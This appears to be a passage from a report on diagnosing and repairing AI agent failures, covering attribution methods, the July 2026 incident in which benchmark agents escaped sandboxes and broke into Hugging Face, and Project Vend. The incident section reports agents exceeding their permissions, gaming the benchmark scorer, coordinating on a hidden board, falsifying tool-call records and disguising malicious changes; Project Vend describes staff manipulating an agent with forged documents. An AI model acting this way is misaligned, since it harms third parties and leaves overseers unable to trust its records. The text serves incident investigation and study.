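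The last visible error is therefore usually not the cause of the failure, and neither is the part of the log with the most errors. To find the cause, someone has to work out which earlier output each later decision relied on. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether correcting the earliest violation alone would have made each run succeed, and an operator of a live agent seldom has a list of required actions to compare the agent's actions with.

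The AgentTether system represents a run as a graph. Each node contains one decision: what the agent observed, how it reasoned, what it did and what result it got. Links connect consecutive decisions, and also distant ones that involve the same record or error. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs from other kinds of task, looks for nodes that seem abnormal, and a second looks for anomalies within the run itself. A language model then names the cause and writes guidance for another attempt.

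With this guidance and some corrections during the rerun, the agent completed 49 of the 83 failed banking tasks. Retrying without any diagnosis completed about 22, more than a quarter of the failures. The corrections accounted for about 10 of the 49, which leaves a gain of roughly 17 for diagnosis and guidance together. This gain is only indirect evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because a hint can help even if it names the wrong cause. Agents also often stopped following the guidance when it came only in the initial message. Across 173 such reruns in three domains, fewer than half still complied after 13 tool calls.

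### Comparing failed and successful runs

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, divide attribution methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal ones. The simplest way to use data is to look for steps that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Software testers have long done this with lines of code, often using the Ochiai score:

score = a / √(F × (a + b)),

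where F is the number of failed runs, a is the number of failed runs that contain the step, and b is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose the shop collects 10 wrongful refunds and 90 correctly handled conversations. In 8 of the 10 failures and 4 of the 90 successes, the agent cites the delivery date of the last parcel in a split order. This step scores 8 / √(10 × 12), or 0.73. The agent looks up the order in all 10 failures, but also in 80 of the successes, so the lookup is less suspicious, with a score of 10 / √(10 × 90), or 0.33.

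Only the ranking of the scores matters. They aren't probabilities, and their values depend on the mix of failures and successes. In a full day of traffic, with 50 failures and 9,950 successes, the same proportions would give 0.26 and 0.07. A step may also score high because it is a symptom of the failure, such as an apology that the agent makes only after something has gone wrong. Since wording differs between conversations, the shop must decide which steps count as the same. It must also count omissions as well as actions, or it won't notice that the agent skipped a check.

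FAMAS, which Ge and colleagues published in 2025, adapts this analysis to multi-agent systems. It runs the failed task repeatedly and compares those runs, which removes the differences between tasks. Those differences could mislead the shop, since split orders may fail more often simply because they are harder. The FAMAS formula also considers how often each agent acts. The method requires many extra runs, and if the failure occurs every time, there are no successful runs to compare with.

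### Constraint checks and trained tracers

If the operator can state what should be true at each step, it can look for the first step where it isn't. For the kettle, the shop might write two constraints:

- The delivery date in the agent's reasoning equals the warehouse's date for the item it is refunding.
- The refund comes no more than 30 days after that item's delivery.

The trace violates both constraints. The second is the rule from the shop's nightly check, and its violation shows only that the refund was wrong. The violation of the first points to the misread date. Checking the first constraint requires a model that can extract a date from free text.

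*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a system for workflows that people assemble from ready-made blocks. A language model writes three kinds of constraint for each block. For example, in a travel planner, the itinerary must exist, the block that writes it must run after the one that gathers travel information, and the plan must stay within the customer's budget. A program checks the recorded run against these constraints and gives each block a suspicion score. The score rises with the share of constraints the block violates and is higher for blocks near the start, because their mistakes can affect more of what follows.

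FlowFixer identified the responsible block more accurately than the methods that Ma, Wang and colleagues compared it with, by 4.8% to 33.1%, and repaired 71.3% of the failed workflows. AgentRx, another method from 2026, also checks constraints at each step. It passes the violations, with the evidence for each, to a judge model that picks the critical step. Both methods use a model to generate the constraints, and that model can misread a vague policy just as a judge model can.

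An operator could also train a model specifically to trace failures, such as AgenTracer. Its training needs far more labelled failures than people can supply by hand, so its creators generated labels automatically by correcting steps in failed runs and planting errors in successful ones. This produced a dataset of about 2,500 traces. Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, question whether automatic labels are reliable for such complicated logs. The location of a planted error is known, but the error may not resemble those that agents make on their own.

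### Counterfactual replay

The methods so far produce hypotheses. The operator can test one with counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded case with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. In the kettle case, the shop would restore the conversation as it stood at 10:02:14, replace the agent's note with "the kettle arrived on 3 April, 41 days ago", connect a stand-in refund tool, and let the agent continue. If the agent now declines the refund, the result supports the hypothesis that the misread date caused the original one.

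DoVer, the system by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, does this for multi-agent systems in four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into trials, each of which begins when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each trial, a model proposes a faulty step and a reason.
3. A model turns the proposal into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent.
4. The system keeps everything before the edited step, reruns the rest, and measures whether the task succeeds or gets further than before.

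If the task now succeeds, the hypothesis gains support. If it still fails although the agents carried out the edit, DoVer rejects the hypothesis. If it fails and the agents didn't carry out the edit, the test is inconclusive. DoVer turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of maths problems with a different agent framework. On the assistant tasks, it confirmed or rejected between 30% and 60% of its hypotheses. Because it edits only the orchestrator's messages, it can't test whether another agent lacked a needed capability, such as searching within a web page.

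Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, skip the initial hypothesis and test every step of a single agent's run. For each step s, a language model proposes K small corrections, with K = 3 in the experiments. The causal responsibility score is

CRS(s) = 1 if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words, because a smaller edit shows more precisely what was wrong.

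Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The share ranged from 21.9% on hard web research questions, where the agent often had not found the necessary information, to 52.4% on school maths. Three things weaken the result:

- CausalFlow executed the corrected runs only on the programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so 354 of the 555 repairs depend on predictions.
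- The counts for the programming tasks don't add up. The results list 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 tasks.
- CausalFlow needs the agent to write its steps in a structured format, which lowered accuracy on school maths from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

On the programming tasks, having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2%. But the rewrites changed more of the text than CausalFlow's repairs did, so they show less about where the fault was.

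An intermittent failure often disappears on an unedited rerun, so a single successful replay of an edited log proves almost nothing. The shop also needs to rerun the unedited version as a control. Suppose it runs each version 20 times, and the agent declines in all 20 edited runs and 13 of the unedited ones. If the edit had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Chance successes are especially likely to distort a score that counts the best of three attempts. If a useless edit still leads to success one time in four, at least one of three useless edits will succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), and the score will wrongly count many steps as causes.

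### One cause or several

The kettle refund casts doubt on the assumption, made in Who&When and many later methods, that each failure has one decisive step. The agent would have declined the refund if it had read the right date. It would probably also have declined if the policy had specified counting from the delivery of the item in question, and a refund tool that rejected late claims would have stopped it in any case. Replay could confirm all three explanations, and choosing which to act on is a decision about how to repair the system.

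Yeonjun In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they thought caused the failure in each of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

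Ma, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in Who&When itself, where they considered the official label uncertain in 14 of the 29 cases they reviewed. Their reasons sometimes overlapped. In nine cases, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were jointly responsible. For example, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, but these percentages are rough because there were only 15 clear cases and 14 uncertain ones.

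The agreement reported in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) is compatible with this finding, despite seeming to contradict it, because its experts had a different task. Each expert named one responsible component and one step. Their first-round agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. People often agree when they must choose one main cause, but they differ on what to include when they may mark everything that contributed. A single label is therefore a reasonable place to start an investigation but a poor standard for grading attribution methods, since a method can lose points for naming another step whose correction would also have rescued the run.

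When several steps could be the cause, the choice between them also depends on a convention. Who&When takes the earliest. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to select the step that explains the failure most directly. In one example, the model linked steps 12, 16 and 19 and selected 16, which matched the human label. Its answer is still a hypothesis, because it only predicts what would have happened after a correction, without testing the correction.

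In and colleagues argue that models looked bad at attribution mainly because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. They ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by number of votes, and compared the ranking with the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The models do better than chance, but 0.44 is still far from a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 53% on the clear cases, so ambiguous labels probably explain only part of the earlier failures.

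Asking three different models once each worked better than asking one model three times, with scores of 0.48 to 0.50 on the long runs. Different models presumably make different mistakes, so a step that several of them choose is worth checking first.

### The cost and limits of replay

Testing every step gets expensive quickly. If a run has n steps and the operator tries K corrections at each, the agent has to redo

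K × n(n − 1) / 2

steps. For a run of 33 steps, the average for the hand-built system in In and colleagues' data, three corrections per step mean 1,584 steps, as much work as 48 complete runs. Repeating each test 20 times to allow for chance brings this to 960 runs for one failure. The operator can save most of that by using a cheaper method to pick two or three suspect steps and replaying only those. DoVer economises in a similar way, with one hypothesis per trial. A run as short as the kettle refund costs little to replay in either case.

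Replay also requires a system that can return to an earlier state. DoVer's logs have to include each model's input and, for browsing agents, the pages they had visited. Ma, Zhang and colleagues exclude systems whose agents work at the same time rather than in turns. The shop would have to restore its order database to how it was at 10:02, even if the warehouse has since corrected it. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the shop can only test a different one.

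The customer's side of the conversation is harder to reproduce than the database. Once the agent declines, her recorded reply ("thank you") no longer makes sense, so a simulated customer has to take over, and simulated customers differ from real people in the ways Zhou, Sun and colleagues found. Replay is impossible when a tool has no safe stand-in and calling it again would send another email or move more money. Investigators of serious incidents often can't replay the failure for this reason and have to rely on the remaining records.

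## Reconstructing a serious incident from logs

The shop needs only one trace and one database to diagnose the kettle refund. In a serious incident, the evidence is spread across several organisations' systems, and some of it may be missing or false. Investigators have to save the records before anything overwrites them and combine the events from every system into one timeline. They must also separate what the agent did from what it wrote about its actions, and test rival explanations against both.

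The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day (page counts from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the longer report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt's Redwood post (2026), which has the same title, summarises this joint work, so it isn't separate evidence.

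### A timeline across two companies

OpenAI could search its own servers, security alerts and training runs. Combined with what Hugging Face found, its account gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other in a shared software store | |
| About 26 May | A team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access | |
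| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff see no need to stop it | |
| 4–7 July | The store crashes under the agents' traffic; OpenAI finds that agents have compromised it, replaces it and resumes testing | |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | The runs continue | Agents break in and lose access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affects its data | The company discloses an incident |
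| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials | The company has already replaced two of them |

The last row connected the two investigations. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. One match might have had an innocent explanation, but all three were hard to explain unless both companies were investigating the same event.

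Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the earlier part of the timeline. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and June, but OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders did not know about it or understand what it meant. A timeline that includes who knew what can reveal this kind of failure, which no agent's trace would show.

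The records for the earlier period are thinner. OpenAI says it saved the compromised store's data before switching to a clean copy on 6 July, but METR's team saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board messages from the ten days leading up to it. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened in that time. OpenAI copied the second board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR found that agents had tried to delete messages but found no successful attempts, and considers it unlikely that they altered the board much. Regular copies to storage that the agents couldn't reach would have provided stronger evidence of whether they had.

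The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR's team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a server's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the test hardly covers long stretches without any. The estimates are accurate enough to put the stages of the incident in order, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first.

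Records must also outlast the delay before anyone looks at them. In a second case, a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August and notification was given on 10 September, 84 days later. An operator that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had none left from the incident by August. The six-month retention period that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems would have been long enough.

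### Samples and counts

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data.

The team first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could identify the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

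OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board and found 1,196 transcripts, which brought METR's total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, agents outside the set could still have written nearly 5% of the messages, so the sample supports little more than "over 95%". Some transcripts also have gaps or stop early, and METR estimates that they cover a little over 90% of the activity.

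With the fuller set, the team discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which the team had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that coordinated many others. The first selection would also exaggerate how readily agents joined the attack, because a search for signs of intrusion tends to leave out agents that saw the board and didn't take part.

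The three headline figures come from different methods:

- **About 1,200 agents** took part in the message board. The number is close to the 1,196 transcripts that the text search returned.
- **Over 70,000 messages and files** passed between them. The board held 1.2 million entries with the agents' usual prefix, but most were fragments of files, which the team reassembled by program. A count based on the transcripts came to about 110,000 messages, probably because it included ones that agents had tried and failed to post.
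- **About 700 agents** joined the attack. A language model made this count by looking for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, so the figure includes helpers who never got in.

The percentage of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board around the time the attack began, over 90% joined. The percentage of all agents is more useful for estimating how often an agent finds such a board, and the percentage of active agents is more useful for predicting what an agent does after finding one.

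OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate and publish. It chose the dates, excluded its own response and how the behaviour arose in training, and could remove confidential information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, demanded the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

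### Actions and descriptions of actions

The record of tool calls was partly false in this case, though an investigator would normally trust it more than anything the agent wrote. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, METR found tool calls whose recorded command or result did not match what had happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

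All the cases of falsification METR found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, but METR argues that it would probably have left some intermediate cases, and METR saw none. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is compatible with METR's finding if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI had not noticed the cases METR found.

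Investigators can check the transcript against a record that the agent can't write to. For the kettle refund, that would be the bank's record of the £40 payment. For the July incident, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access on 13 July. This matches the transcripts, which have a different owner and show agents noticing that day that their access no longer worked.

Descriptions of changes need the same check. Some agents at Hugging Face gave malicious changes harmless-sounding labels, such as a note calling one change temporary diagnostics. An investigator who sorted the changes by their labels would have put these with routine maintenance.

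### Why the agents did it

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August account similarly describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

The order of events supports METR's explanation. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. If the flag had been their only goal, they could have submitted it and stopped. They carried on because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts too and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flag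 would have passed.

METR also had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The team didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent may have wanted to see earlier attempts because it was interested in either the scorer or solutions. The percentages therefore add little to the argument from the order of events.

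The agents seem to have looked for a way around their tasks because many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. But OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, and agents on impossible tasks presumably use more of their budget. Separating the two causes would require giving agents equal budgets on possible and impossible tasks. METR couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

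In related preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents with the prompt and harness of its coding product compromised infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents with a plain research prompt. This is good evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't show what started the July incident. METR also couldn't determine why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether their plan would otherwise have worked.

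### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of the direct evidence about motive is text that the agents wrote before they acted. It can show what information an agent had. For example, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." It is therefore unlikely that this agent had simply misunderstood its permissions.

The agents also seem to have written their reasoning without an audience in mind. At least 20% of them showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that any tried to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. If a developer punished models for writing down bad intentions, the models might keep the intentions and stop writing them down.

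The written reasoning is still incomplete. METR's searches found very little text about hiding from people, although malicious changes had harmless-sounding labels that were likely to mislead anyone who read them. A written intention is therefore fairly strong evidence, especially if a matching action follows, but not finding one is only weak evidence of innocence.

An investigator can treat the text as a claim and look for ways to check it. In the kettle trace, the wrong date in the agent's note also appears in the order lookup, and a refund follows at once, so the note is consistent with the records before and after it. If the agent had written that it was refunding the kettle because the customer sounded upset, no record could have confirmed that reason, and the shop would have had to rerun the conversation with a calm customer to test it.

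The agents wrote their July reasoning in a shorthand that METR's team sometimes could not interpret. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts word for word, so outsiders depend on METR's paraphrases for the rest.

### AI as the investigator

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person would need more than 30 working years to read them all, so METR's team gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran 12 searches over the whole set and wrote well over a thousand pages.

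The analyst agents made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one didn't say plainly that a mislabelled change was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. A model from another developer would have been a better analyst, or at least a useful check.

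*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents investigate more ordinary failures. The study used microservices, small programs that call one another to run a larger application, where a fault in one can cause symptoms several calls away. Ten combinations of agent framework and model each investigated 500 cases from a benchmark of deliberately planted faults, producing 5,000 trajectories. For every case, the researchers also mapped the fault's true path from source to symptom.

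They scored three things. Acc@1 is the share of cases in which the agent names the right source. Node F1 compares the set of services in the agent's account, V, with the true set, V\*. Edge F1 does the same for the links between services, E and E\*:

Node F1 = 2|V ∩ V\*| / (|V| + |V\*|)

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E\*| / (|E| + |E\*|)

Suppose a slow database delays the order service, which delays the checkout, which delays the shop's website. An agent correctly identifies the database as the source and lists all four services, so its Node F1 is 1. But it claims that the database delayed each of the other three services directly. Only one of those three links is correct, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33. An engineer who relied on this account might repair the database and never learn that the order service passes delays on to the checkout.

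Lu and colleagues found that agents that named the right source often gave a poor account of how the fault had spread, and that accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. They cite a similar result from the benchmark OpenRCA 2.0, where 76.0% of agents identified a correct source but only 61.5% followed a verified path. Successful agents used each piece of evidence to decide what to look at next, while the others drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. One agent reached the faulty service at step 37 but never examined its measurements, and blamed a service that the fault had only affected.

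Wrong diagnoses came from overlooked evidence, misread evidence or claims with no evidence behind them. To prevent these errors, Lu and colleagues built DIAGGUARD, which adds one component that ties the diagnosis to evidence and another that verifies it. On two further benchmarks, it raised Acc@1 in every configuration tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest gains could be due to chance, because one of these benchmarks has only 57 cases, where 3.5 points would amount to two cases.

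The planted faults were also easier to investigate than the July incident because nothing in those systems was trying to falsify the logs. An investigator who uses AI on a case like the July incident can still apply the main idea, which is to require a specific record for every link in the proposed chain of events. People can then check the links one at a time, which is far less work than reading every transcript.

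## Changing prompts, policies and procedures

An operator who knows why a run failed still has to decide what to change. Even the kettle refund could be fixed with a clearer policy, a procedure that makes the agent look up the right date, or a refund tool that rejects late claims. Project Vend, a small shop run by an AI agent, shows the results of making changes like these to a real agent over several months.

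### Project Vend

Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money in the first phase. It quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times for new products, gave away too many items and discounts, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

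For phase two, the operators changed nearly everything except the model's training:

| Change | Problem in phase one | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, instead of 3.7 | Weak business decisions | No separate figure |
| Required research on price and delivery time before a quote | Unrealistic quotes | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic quotes |
| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory system | Sales below cost | No separate figure |
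| Web browser, customer database, payment links, reminders | Too few tools | Research tools helped with the required checks |
| A second agent as "CEO" | Discounts and free items | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but more refunds and store credits |
| A third agent for custom merchandise | One agent did everything | Many of its products made a decent profit |

The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts the required checking procedure among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research its price and delivery time before answering.

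The CEO, an agent named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. It denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Each of these costs the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. An operator who tracked only discounts would have seen an 80% improvement. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite the CEO. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so the CEO was a poor check on Claudius. Some nights the two chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence", until the operators changed the prompts.

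### Staff and journalists test the new version

Phase two made Claudius better at honest business, but staff could still manipulate it. The operators had added no new defences against this. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to make the offer. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the CEO agent, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected the real CEO.

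Anthropic then let the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom try both versions. In a reporter's account republished by To Vima, the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which Claudius announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

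The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO, arrived after a week. At first it refused price cuts and special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and forged board minutes that suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. The CEO accepted both documents, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. They could test this by replaying the forged minutes with a short history and a long one. A tool that rejected any price below cost would have protected the shop in either case, as long as Claudius couldn't change the limit. In phase two, Claudius could see what each item had cost but could still sell it for less.

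The gains of phase two can't be credited to any one change, because the models, prompts and tools all changed during the same months, the phases had no clear boundary, and the shop opened new locations. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer were requested. The customers varied less in the newsroom test, but the new model and the CEO were introduced together, after the journalists had already had a week's practice. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. This is plausible, since the checks addressed a specific error and the quotes changed as expected, but Anthropic has published no experiment that isolates their effect.

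### Choosing what to edit

An operator can separate the effects of several changes by running the same tasks with different combinations of them. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such experiments to train a system that predicts from a new run which change would help. Methods that identify a faulty step don't show which change would help, because the cause could be an outdated policy, a vague prompt or a tool setting.

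DAAF starts from a registry, a list of everything in the agent that the operator is prepared to edit. Each entry has an identifier, a type, a location, a current version and at least one replacement that the operator has written and validated in advance. For the tests on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the registry had five entries:

- The support procedure, which DAAF could switch from a manual to a workflow.
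- The main policy, with a variant that adds guidance on handling evidence.
- The instruction prompt, with a variant that adds a fixed reminder about diagnosis or verification.
- The system template, with a similar reminder.
- The setting that lets the agent call several tools at once, which DAAF could switch off.

The failure detector uses weak signals to estimate whether a run needs attention. It combines anomalies in the trace, user feedback and, where the same case has run more than once, disagreement between the runs. It treats a missing signal as unknown, so a customer's silence doesn't count as evidence that all went well. The anomaly signal depends mostly on explicit tool errors and repetition, so it would not have caught the kettle refund, which had neither.

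Next, DAAF predicts the effect of each replacement. The effect of one edit can depend on which others are already in place, so Yuan and colleagues average over different orders of making them:

φ(c) = average over orders π of [R(P ∪ {c}) − R(P)].

Here c is the replacement being evaluated, P is the set of replacements before c in the order π, and R is the chance that the task succeeds with a given set of replacements in place. The operator applies the replacements one after another in a random order, notes how much the success rate changes when c is added, and averages the changes over many orders. Game theorists use the same average, called the Shapley value, to divide a group's earnings among its members.

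Suppose the online shop tests two edits on cases with split orders:

| Edits in place | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Clearer policy | 20% |
| Required date lookup | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

If the policy is added first, it adds nothing, and the lookup then adds 70 points. If the lookup is added first, it adds 10 points, and the policy then adds 60. Averaged over both orders, the policy adds 30 points and the lookup adds 40. If the shop had tested the policy alone, it would have discarded a useful edit.

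Yuan and colleagues estimated these effects on 220 training tasks. They used two random orders per task and ran each order twice. An order takes six runs, one with no replacements and one after each of the five, which makes 5,280 runs in all. A model then learned to predict the effects from the request, the trace, the current text and a description of the replacement. For a new failure, DAAF therefore needs no replays. It gives one of three verdicts:

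- **No change**, if the detector finds too little evidence of a failure.
- **Unresolved**, if the run looks like a failure but no replacement has enough predicted benefit.
- **Repair**, with the one replacement that has the highest predicted benefit.

The test covered 114 new tasks. The unedited agent had failed 83 of them and solved 31. The table compares DAAF with a plain rerun and with a language model that read the trace and chose from the same five replacements.

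| Method | Correct first choice | Failed runs recovered | Successful runs broken | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without edits | | 12.05% | | 28.66% |
| Language model chooses | 40.96% | 35.74% | 19.35% | 47.95% |
| DAAF | 80.72% | 62.65% | 3.23% | 71.93% |

A random choice would have been correct 37% of the time, so the language model did little better than guessing. Measuring the effects of edits evidently provides information that a model can't easily get by reading one trace.

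The detector added little to this result. When it compared a failed run with a successful one, it scored the failed run higher only 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. DAAF probably broke few successful runs more because the edits it chose were mostly harmless than because it could identify which runs to leave alone.

Most of the improvement also seems to have come from one edit. When Yuan and colleagues tried five replacements one at a time in the training tasks, four of them changed the outcome in about 1% of cases or fewer. The overall average was 11%, which implies that the fifth changed it in about half. The fifth was apparently the switch from the support manual to the workflow, since they later tried the other four as second edits on top of DAAF's choice. A rule that always made this switch might have come close to DAAF's results. As in Project Vend, telling the agent what to do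 and in what order seems to have helped more than a general reminder. The reminder in the instruction prompt did help as a second edit, raising recovery from 63% to 82%.

The regression rate of 3.23% is one broken run out of 31, so the true rate could be as high as 17%. Even 3.23% would be far too high for the online shop. The benchmark's agent failed most of its tasks, while the refund agent wrongly refunds only 50 customers a day. If a repair broke 3.23% of the other 9,950 conversations, it would add about 320 errors a day and fix at most 50.

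### From a diagnosis to a new harness

FlowFixer, the repair system for workflows made of ready-made blocks, writes its own edits, whereas DAAF doesn't write any of its replacements. Ma, Wang and colleagues gave FlowFixer a table that assigns a repair strategy to each type of cause. It adds constraints to a vague prompt, a format check for a badly formatted answer, and a retry for an unreliable service. It then builds the repair from five operations: insert, remove, replace, append and swap. The table stops the system from responding to every failure by adding another sentence to the prompt, which is often the easiest edit but not always the right one. Before running a repaired workflow, FlowFixer checks whether the edit is compatible with the neighbouring blocks and the overall task, to avoid testing repairs that have no chance of working.

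*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model edit the whole harness, including tools, retry logic and memory. The model reads failed runs and assigns each one a cause, such as an ambiguous prompt or a wrong tool definition. If it attributes a failure to the agent's model, it proposes no edit. The system combines the proposals from many failures and gives priority to those that recur. It keeps an edit only if the targeted failures decrease and results on a separate set of cases don't get worse. It records every version so that a person can undo an edit later.

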